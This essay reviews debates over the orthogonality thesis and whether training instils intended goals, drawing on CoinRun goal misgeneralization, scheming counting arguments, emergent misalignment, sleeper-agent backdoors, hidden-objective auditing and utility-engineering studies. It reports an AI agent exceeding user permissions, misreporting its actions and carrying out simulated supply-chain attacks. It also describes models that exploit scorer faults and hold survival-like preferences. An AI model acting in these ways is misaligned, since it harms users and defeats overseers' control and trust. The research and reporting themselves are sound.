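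People sometimes appear to change their deepest aims without judging the change by their old ones. A stockbroker who becomes a monk, for example, presumably doesn't base the decision on whether it will make him richer. Häggström thinks people are flexible partly because they lack a clear view of their own final goals. But a trained network might also lack a clear view of its goal, since no line of its code states it. His argument shows how an intelligent machine could reflect on its goal and keep it, which is enough for Bostrom's thesis, though it doesn't show that every intelligent machine would.

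### Knowing what is right and doing it

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. The 2023 essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a mind able to grasp mathematical facts would probably grasp moral ones too. We can imagine a genius who rejects evolution but reasons superbly about everything else, yet we don't expect advanced AI to be like that. Likewise, being able to imagine a brilliant AI that only wants to make paperclips gives us little reason to expect one.

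According to Häggström, moral facts would stop the machine only if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and any such agent that learned it would act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström calls the combination a tall order.

The step from learning moral facts to acting on them is especially doubtful. A swindler may know that it is wrong to take a widow's savings and take them anyway. Philosophers who hold that moral knowledge always motivates can reply that he doesn't sincerely judge the theft wrong but only knows that other people call it wrong. This reply preserves the link between knowledge and motive, but it makes moral knowledge harder to have. A machine that could predict exactly what people would condemn might then still lack moral knowledge. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent could plan perfectly and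 still lack a faculty needed to understand moral facts fully.

People who learn that cruelty is wrong usually also feel sympathy and shame, which on the standard biological account are partly products of evolution. It is therefore hard to tell from human experience how far the knowledge alone would motivate someone who felt neither.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the nature of action itself, and Armstrong mentions a proposal by A. Kornai to apply Gewirth's argument to AI. On Gewirth's view, anyone who acts needs freedom and well-being, so every agent must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to all other agents. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs to trap her opponent's king, but she doesn't think he has a duty to let her, and she can consistently defend her own.

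Even a machine that discovered moral truth and followed it might harm humans. Suppose, as Häggström does, that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. The machine would then have reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which is surely not the human body. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure.

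Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the truth might lie between these extremes. If machines revise their goals as they reflect, those goals may drift and eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, they could settle almost anywhere, whereas the moral realist hopes they would all settle in the same place. There might instead be a few dozen stable sets of goals. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom's graph suggests, and would need to give each machine initial goals close to a stable set they found acceptable.

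### Is a single-minded paperclip maker stupid?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), finds the scenario incoherent. He argues that a machine clever enough to rearrange matter and rewire brains would not cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding of its instructions. In his view, weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

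This is a good reply to stories in which a machine misunderstands a request. If a factory manager asks an intelligent assistant to make as many paperclips as possible, she doesn't mean that it should melt down the town's cars, and an assistant that can't work this out isn't very intelligent. But Bostrom's paperclip maker may know exactly what its makers meant and not care, because it wants paperclips. Similarly, biologists who use contraception know why sexual desire evolved, and they ignore that "purpose" without misunderstanding it.

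The remaining part of the objection is that wanting nothing except paperclips is itself stupid. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as a *thick concept*, one that both describes a thing and evaluates it. In everyday speech, someone who devotes his life to something pointless may well seem less intelligent for that reason. People can use the word this way, but that wouldn't make the machine worse at getting steel.

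### An agent with reason to change its own goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of Bostrom's claim. In the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each combination is possible in at least one environment. They accept the weak version and argue against the strong one, using examples of machines that would do better by their own standards if they changed their goals.

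In their main example, a machine promises a woman called Alice a reward if she is nice to it rather than mean. Suppose the machine's only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It will get 20 if she is mean and 100 if she is nice, but the reward would use up 10. Once Alice has been nice, the machine can have 90 paperclips by giving her the reward or 100 by breaking its promise, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine gets only 20.

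The machine could instead rewrite its utility function so that a broken promise counts as a loss of 50, and let Alice see the change. Paying her would then score 90 and breaking the promise would score 100 − 50 = 50, so she can trust it to pay. She is nice, and the machine ends up with 90 paperclips instead of 20. Changing its goal was therefore the right choice by the standard of its old goal. A reputation for honesty might also persuade Alice, but it counts for less when a machine that has cheated can rewrite itself and ask for trust again.

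The argument applies only when others can see at least part of the machine's utility function and the machine depends on how they treat it. Miller and colleagues accept that a machine far more powerful than everything around it could keep whatever goal it had. A machine with a few strong rivals would probably change its goal somewhat. Machines competing fiercely with many equals might end up with nearly the same goal, even if they began with very different ones.

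This counts against assuming that a machine will keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent machine would see gains from changing its goal that a less intelligent one would miss. Bostrom himself says that being able to make credible promises is a reason for an agent to change its goals. None of this contradicts the claim that such combinations of intelligence and goals could exist in principle.

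### What a mind must notice

Some writers use "strong orthogonality" for the different claim that an intelligent agent with a bizarre goal would be no harder to make than one with a familiar goal, provided the goals were equally hard to achieve. Heylighen's main objection applies more directly to this claim.

He starts with the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter before acting. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are

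30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

sequences to consider, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess there is no limit to what could happen next. Animals cope because their values direct their attention. A hungry animal notices the smell of food, and if it hears a twig crack it forgets the food and looks for a predator. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together for this reason. A mind that built a neutral picture of the world and then judged every possible action by its effect on paperclips would never finish thinking.

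No successful mind works by examining every possibility, and the paperclip maker doesn't have to either. AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining instead of searching through 10^88 sequences, and it learned this by training to win board games, which no animal evolved to do. A program trained to play the version of chess in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces would learn to focus on different moves.

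Heylighen concedes that a system can progress through small improvements if it has values for judging whether each step is in the right direction. But a "value" here can be just an estimate of progress, like the 9 points the game player in the last section learned to assign to opening a door. Any capable mind probably needs such estimates, and they have to suit its final goal. It doesn't follow that the final goal must be sensible, or that the mind must also feel hunger or kindness.

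The information the dam program needs depends on its goal. To avoid flooding houses, it needs their locations, but not information about the newts in the ponds downstream. If its goal were to protect newts, it would need information about the ponds. But if someone reverses the original score so that the program tries to flood houses, it still needs the locations of the houses. Opposite goals require the same information, so a mind that is good at noticing what people care about also has much of what it would need to harm them.

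Heylighen's argument therefore rules out intelligent minds with no sense of relevance, but not minds with strange goals. It suggests, though, that some strange goals would be hard to combine with wide-ranging ability. AlphaZero could play its games millions of times, but nobody can replay ordinary life that way. Language models got much of their sense of relevance from human writing, which also expresses human values. To build a machine that was good at everything but cared only about sand, someone would have to find another source for that sense of relevance, or find a way to separate it from human values.

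Heylighen also thinks that obsession with a single goal would make a machine inflexible. That would be true of a machine that thought only about paperclips. But a capable machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would also think about steel prices, the weather and its suppliers' moods, because all of these affect how many paperclips it can make.

### From possible to likely

Bostrom noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. Readers and writers often lose sight of this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong for moving from the claim that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with almost any goal to the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. Readers could easily take the second claim to mean that a highly intelligent agent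 is about equally likely to have any goal, though Armstrong probably didn't intend that.

The thesis would be equally true whether a training method always produced the same one of a thousand possible final goals or produced each of them equally often. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* gives the biological example of a species that works towards its own extinction, which is possible but which nobody should expect natural selection to produce.

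Even when used carefully, the thesis gives a reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will have good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean roughly that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare, the moral good or a dislike of power. Armstrong likewise regards it mainly as a warning to designers. The goals they want a machine to have are a small part of the possible range, and they can't count on its intelligence to correct their mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) goes further, stating that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". The thesis supports only the weaker claim that they need not emerge. Whether they do depends on how people build and train the system.

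## Can designers choose the goals that a trained system acquires?

When developers train a system by reward, they choose what earns the reward. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores, and quite different motives can lead to the same score. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI trained to paint your barn red might end up caring about red barns, or it might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or your approving looks. Any of these motives would get the barn painted and earn the same reward.

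An AI trained to paint barns red might care about red barns or might just like bright colours, and its designers would find out which only when circumstances changed. Once the barn was finished, an AI that cared about red barns would stop, while one that liked bright colours might go on to paint other things.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged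 the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

During training, getting the coin, running to the right and running to the tall wall at the end had always earned the same 10 points. Further tests suggested that the agent was running right and not looking for the wall. The network's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the one that guided the agent's moves, so it is hard to say that even this small system had one goal.

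Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, and they distinguish it from plain incompetence. An agent that walks into a wall and stays there also scores badly, but it isn't pursuing the wrong goal. Their formal test compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other that it is following a rule that aims at nothing. If the agent scores badly in the new levels and, on average,

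p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second, the agent is competently pursuing something its designers did not intend. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the test identifies a goal by how well it accounts for behaviour.

The agent's score can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it 55.5 per cent of the time, because the coin was often in its path. An agent trained in the usual way on 100,000 levels did only 3.63 points better, possibly only because it had learned not to get stuck or fall into lava. Anyone who saw the trained agent pick up the coin in more than half the levels might have concluded that it wanted coins.

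Langosco and colleagues found other mistakes of this kind. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. In another game, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent often treated this instrumental goal as a final one, collecting all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

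More varied training helped a great deal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go after it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, after which the agent could find it anywhere. Training in a maze needed more variation. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

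In each case the designers knew what had gone wrong. Once you know that an agent has confused the coin with the end of the level, you can move the coin. The 2023 follow-up introduced a method meant to reduce the need for this knowledge. Its agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and it did turn back for the coin. But an assistant trained on millions of conversations may have confused things that nobody has thought to separate.

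### Is evolution a precedent?

Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection has already provided a large-scale test of this question. It "trained" humans to reproduce, but humans ended up wanting other things, as their use of contraception shows. They also note that people queue for video games, while sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, even though a man could have hundreds of children through a sperm bank.

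Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay one dollar to have a million children born next year each carry one of their chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is equivalent to about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9 per cent said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the result too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

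*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, is more useful than the poll because it explains why selection missed its target. Evolution gave squirrels an urge to bury nuts because that was much easier to produce than a brain that understood winter, starvation and reproduction, and wanted descendants. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could have had such a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work similarly, strengthening whichever mechanism most easily improves the score, even if it leaves the system with an urge that nobody wanted.

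Jacob Cannell replies that the experiment was a success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led animals to abandon reproduction, we might have found the ruins of intelligent species that had died out.

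Critics in the discussion of Cannell's essay answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. A gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours would spread even if every copy of it made the whole species slightly less fertile and the species shrank towards extinction. On this measure, a large human population doesn't show that people do what selection favours.

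Cannell's argument does show that a mind can serve a target it doesn't care about, provided its circumstances are such that pursuing its own goals also serves that target. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what happens when those circumstances change. In *A lot of people want kids. So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They think most parents would be delighted if it were safe, because parents want healthy children, not copies of their DNA.

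Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not its target. Selection favoured dark moths on sooty trees and pale moths on clean ones. In humans, it favoured the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, which people still have. On this account, humans got roughly the motives that selection favoured, and an AI selected for kindness might turn out kind.

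This is a fair correction, and it fits Tooby and Cosmides' description of organisms as adaptation-executers. But designers still have a problem, because they also reward particular behaviour in particular circumstances while hoping for a general disposition. "Selected for running right" describes what happened to the CoinRun agent quite well, though its designers wanted it to seek the coin.

### Which differences matter

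Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training are too different for us to infer much about one from the other. Natural selection changes genes, the genes help to build a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. At a conservative two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection makes its next small change. Selection doesn't correct the brain's learning during that time. Developers don't train AI this way, and Pope thinks it would be very foolish to do so.

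He also denies that modern people are like a system trained in one environment and then used in another. Someone born today learns from modern surroundings, starting in infancy. A Stone Age hunter and a modern office worker are the products of separate training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that natural selection can shape an animal's motives only through its genome, which contains far less information than its brain. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network directly. They think it resembles a person's learning more than evolution, and people often learn what others teach them. A child whose entire community regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably grow up thinking so too.

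Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's standard is too strict. If people could learn only from cases with the same mechanism as the one at hand, they would have to reject most arguments from precedent.

The CoinRun experiments make some of this dispute unnecessary. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents directly, with no genome in between, and the agents still learned to run right. Fine control over the parameters couldn't prevent this, because two goals that produce the same behaviour on the training data also produce the same score. The same network, with the same parameters, then pursued the wrong goal in new levels. This is direct evidence of the failure that evolution was supposed to illustrate, although it comes from a simple system.

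Other differences do help designers. Natural selection has no foresight, so it couldn't expose early humans to contraceptives in preparation for a time when people could have sex without reproducing. Developers can look at what a system does, change its training and try again. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to domestication, since breeders also choose the circumstances in which they judge their animals. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

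The same essay points out that a language model already has some concept of helpfulness, learned from text, before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Reward can build on that concept, whereas selection couldn't attach a motive to reproductive fitness in squirrels because nothing in their brains represented it. This difference considerably weakens the argument from squirrels, but it doesn't guarantee that training will attach the motive to the right concept, since a model can represent human welfare accurately without acting on it.

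Breeding is also only partly reassuring. The essay's example is dogs bred to superhuman intelligence without any change in what they want. Such dogs might love their owners and still replace them with artificial owners that throw the ball more often.

### Counting the goals that fit

If many goals fit the training data and the designers wanted only a few of them, training might seem likely to produce one of the others. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning, in which an X is much more likely than a Y when a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y.

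The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied it to *scheming*, in which a system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another aim later. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to behave well until training ends. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

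Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. They take an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of rules that assign some answer to every problem is

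19,999^100,000,000

The network trained on 992 problems. A rule can get all of those right and give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so nearly every rule that fits the training data is useless for the rest. Yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

Some networks do well on the training examples and badly on new ones, so the success of ordinary training on new examples isn't just due to a limit on what networks can represent. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks. In one demonstration, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples. Nearby settings of the parameters did almost perfectly on the training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training passed close to these settings but didn't end up in them.

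Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments rely on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. For example, treating every orientation of a falling die as equally likely would wrongly predict that it usually comes to rest on an edge or corner.

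In the discussion that followed, the AI researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes defended a revised count, of parameter settings instead of rules. More settings usually produce a simple rule than a complicated one. In a toy network with 30 on-off switches, a rule that needs 10 of them in particular positions leaves 20 free, so 2^20, or about a million, settings produce it. A rule that needs 25 leaves five free, so only 2^5, or 32, settings produce it. Likewise, many more settings produce addition than a huge table of arbitrary answers.

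The revised argument no longer implies that networks can't learn to add, but designers still have a problem, because the simplest goal that fits the data may not be the one they had in mind. "Run right" was presumably simpler for the CoinRun agent than "find the coin". The argument now depends very little on the number of unwanted goals and mostly on which goals a training method favours, and people have to study the method to find that out.

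The CoinRun results are also somewhat encouraging here. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, an agent could have scored perfectly by fetching the coin in those particular levels and running right in all the others, or by following any of countless other odd rules. The agent mostly learned to go for the coin, so its goal was not chosen at random from all the rules that fitted the training levels.

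Scheming is harder to dismiss in this way. Byrnes points out that if a system understands its training well enough, it can behave well in every training example whatever its goals are, so more varied examples wouldn't distinguish between the goals it might have. No CoinRun agent could do this. The argument therefore depends on how well a system can plan and whether it cares about what happens after training, and counting goals doesn't establish either.

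Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. This seems too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't show that its probability is as low as one in a thousand. They also give positive reasons to think scheming unlikely, but discuss them only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions that change gradually as the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to switch its behaviour abruptly at a subtle cue.

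Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal in the sense the counting argument needs. In their view, it learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may then describe those habits as a goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They say there need be no precise answer, because selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They may be right about frogs, but designers still need to know how a trained system will behave in unfamiliar situations, such as the equivalent of a frog seeing a black pellet instead of a fly.

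### What language models have picked up

Some unwanted behaviour of language models, such as flattering users because raters liked it, comes from choosing the wrong reward. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the flattery as a sign that a model has acquired something like a basic drive to please. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that the objective is at fault, since developers also wanted an assistant that people would enjoy using. If so, the training produced the behaviour it rewarded, and developers could choose a better objective.

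*Emergent misalignment* describes a clearer failure to predict what training will instil. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

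Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had said it was for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The change seems to have depended on what the examples suggested about the assistant's character, since hiding a flaw from a trusting customer suggests a different character than writing one for a class. Betley and colleagues had not intended to make the model malicious, and most of its answers were still acceptable, even to the selected questions.

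In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with different learning schedules could reach an equally low loss without the broad change in behaviour, and found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training helped to predict its scores on them afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the model was like beforehand, and the developers didn't choose all of that when they picked the new examples.

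Developers can also give a model a very odd aim on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to please the automated scorers used in training, including by exploiting their faults. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 such faults, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these faults. It also exploited the faults they had left out of this step, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was rewarded for. The model added chocolate even to recipes where it didn't belong.

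The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The result suggests that designers can instil a strange aim and that outsiders can sometimes uncover it. It is weaker evidence about aims that arise by accident, because these researchers knew which aim they had instilled, while a real developer would have no known answer to check against.

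Removing an implanted disposition can be harder than adding it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger.

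The most direct way to choose a system's character is to describe it in writing. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes the values and conduct it wants Claude to have, and uses it in training. In the basic technique, which dates from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and later training rewards answers that a model judges to follow those principles better.

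Sharan Maiya and colleagues tested a version of this in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small models whose parameters are public to take on 11 characters, each described in a short list of statements. The characters included a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. The models took on the characters, and when users tried to talk them out of it, the trained models stayed in character better than models that only had instructions in the prompt. The training hardly reduced the models' general abilities.

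That is a success for designers, and the malevolent character shows that the method can produce unpleasant characters too. It also supports the orthogonality thesis a little, though these models were far from superintelligent and all 11 characters are ones a person might have. The tests measured only how the models talked. A model that talks in a caring way might stop acting that way during a long task in which caring got in the way, much as the CoinRun agent stopped pursuing coins when the level changed.

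### Finishing the job and staying within bounds

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

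According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a difficult balance between making an agent push through obstacles and keeping it within its permissions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

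Training might produce this because, in most tasks, finishing the job and doing what the user wants amount to the same thing, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did. The two differ when the only way to finish is to do something the user hasn't allowed. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute put the model in simulated computer networks and watched for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that others rely on. The model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The still earlier GPT-5.5, which had a smaller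 set of tests, completed none.

In some runs the model continued after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, then went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden. Misunderstanding can't explain those runs. However, the tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

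Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that unusual cases are the ones to look at, because an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would behave alike in ordinary use. Barnett and colleagues reply that bad behaviour is rare, and that it is unreasonable to attribute everyday good behaviour to a hidden motive without specific evidence.

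That is a good reason not to assume that every friendly chatbot is scheming. But developers still have reason to worry about a model that exceeds its permissions in more than a quarter of a set of tests, even if they don't suspect it of scheming. It may have learned to put finishing a task ahead of staying within its permissions.

Barnett and colleagues have more faith in repeated correction. They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released each model, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this method stops working once a system is powerful enough to resist correction, so the last fix has to come before then. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports both sides. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within bounds,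 so control had not improved along with ability.

Developers are also automating some of the correction. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated ten target failures. This could make each round of correction much faster, but a person or system still has to notice a failure before it can become a target.

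## Do models trained on human writing inherit the goals evolution gave humans?

Developers choose a language model's training objective, but other people wrote most of the text it learns from. Those people got hungry, envied their neighbours, loved their children and feared death, and they wrote about all of it. A model trained on this writing could pick up evolved motives even though nothing like natural selection produced the model. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it had no human writing from which to pick up such motives.

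When a woman in a story hears footsteps behind her on a dark road, a model has to represent something about fear to predict the next sentence well, such as that she will probably walk faster and that seeing a neighbour would relieve her. The model can learn this without being rewarded for being afraid, much as it can learn some chess by predicting the moves in recorded games.

When a model is trained on a story about a woman being followed, it has to predict the man following her as well as the woman. After this first stage of training, it can continue text as many different characters. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant by reinforcing answers that suit this character. The model may also acquire motives that come with the character. Since people tend to imagine a helpful assistant as a kind of person, and most people don't want to die, those motives may include wanting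 to stay alive.

A model can represent a motive without expressing it, and express it without acting on it. A novelist who invents a jealous husband understands jealousy and puts it into words without acting on it herself. Expressing a motive and acting on it are closer together for an AI agent, because it acts by writing. A model can write a story about a computer that copies itself to escape deletion without copying anything. But if it writes the command to make the copy and a program runs that command, the files are copied, even if the model was in some sense only playing a part.

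### Published writing and its villains

Heylighen expects what models inherit from human writing to be mostly benign. A model picks words that plausibly continue the text so far, and authors mostly write things their readers will find acceptable. For example, a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" is far more likely to choose "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport". He applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. A language model asked to maximise paperclip production might suggest new materials, but it wouldn't suggest human flesh, because people don't propose that when they write about factories, except possibly in commentary on the thought experiment itself.

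That exception may be larger than Heylighen suggests. Besides the commentary, many novels and films depict machines that turn on their makers, and a model answering as an AI is in much the same position as those machines. Crime novels are also full of plans for murder and theft, which Heylighen thinks are highly unlikely to appear in the training text. The author usually condemns the murderer, but a model has to predict the murderer's lines as well as the detective's. The likely ending of "Killing innocent people is" depends on whether it appears in an essay on ethics or in a villain's speech.

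Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, suggest that people's writing about decisions and resources is full of survival habits refined by evolution, and that a model trained to predict this writing learns those habits as part of sensible reasoning. They and Heylighen agree that models absorb motives from text, but disagree about which ones matter. A model's behaviour depends on which passages its present situation resembles, so counting the kind and the cruel passages wouldn't settle the disagreement.

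### Fitting numbers to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models prefer. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

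P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 2, the kayak has 1, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are coherent.

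The larger models' choices fitted better. They also rarely formed circles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes formed such a circle, compared with the quarter expected if a coin toss decided every choice.

Some of the preferences look like evolved ones. Mazeika and colleagues gave a fitness score to outcomes in which an AI is copied. The score is the copy's similarity to the AI multiplied by the outcome's reproductive benefit, which is very close to the rB term in Hamilton's rule. Some models' utilities had a correlation of more than 50 per cent with the score. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences reversed in the future. But they were more averse to power that depends on physical force, which doesn't look like human ambition for power.

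None of this shows that the models were reasoning about means to an end, because people's preferences are fairly coherent too, and a model that got better at imitating a person would also become more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such reasoning separately, using 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or a bad result. Suppose working hard brings a promotion 70 per cent of the time and taking it easy brings one 20 per cent of the time. If promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, working hard should be worth 7 as a means and taking it easy 2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. When the researchers swapped in unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the utilities no longer fitted the pattern.

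This control shows that the utilities follow how the world works and that the method can't fit every possible pattern. But people who write about jobs also value hard work partly because it leads to promotion, so a model could reproduce the pattern by copying their judgements. A better control would put the odd rule into the question, by telling the model about a firm that promotes only lazy people. If the model still preferred hard work there, it would probably be repeating a familiar judgement. If it changed its preference, that would rule out only shallow copying, because a model that imitated a sensible employee well would change its preference too.

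### Letting the model decline to choose

The most widely quoted of these results concern human lives. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries using two answer scales. It favoured some countries over others, much as before, on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

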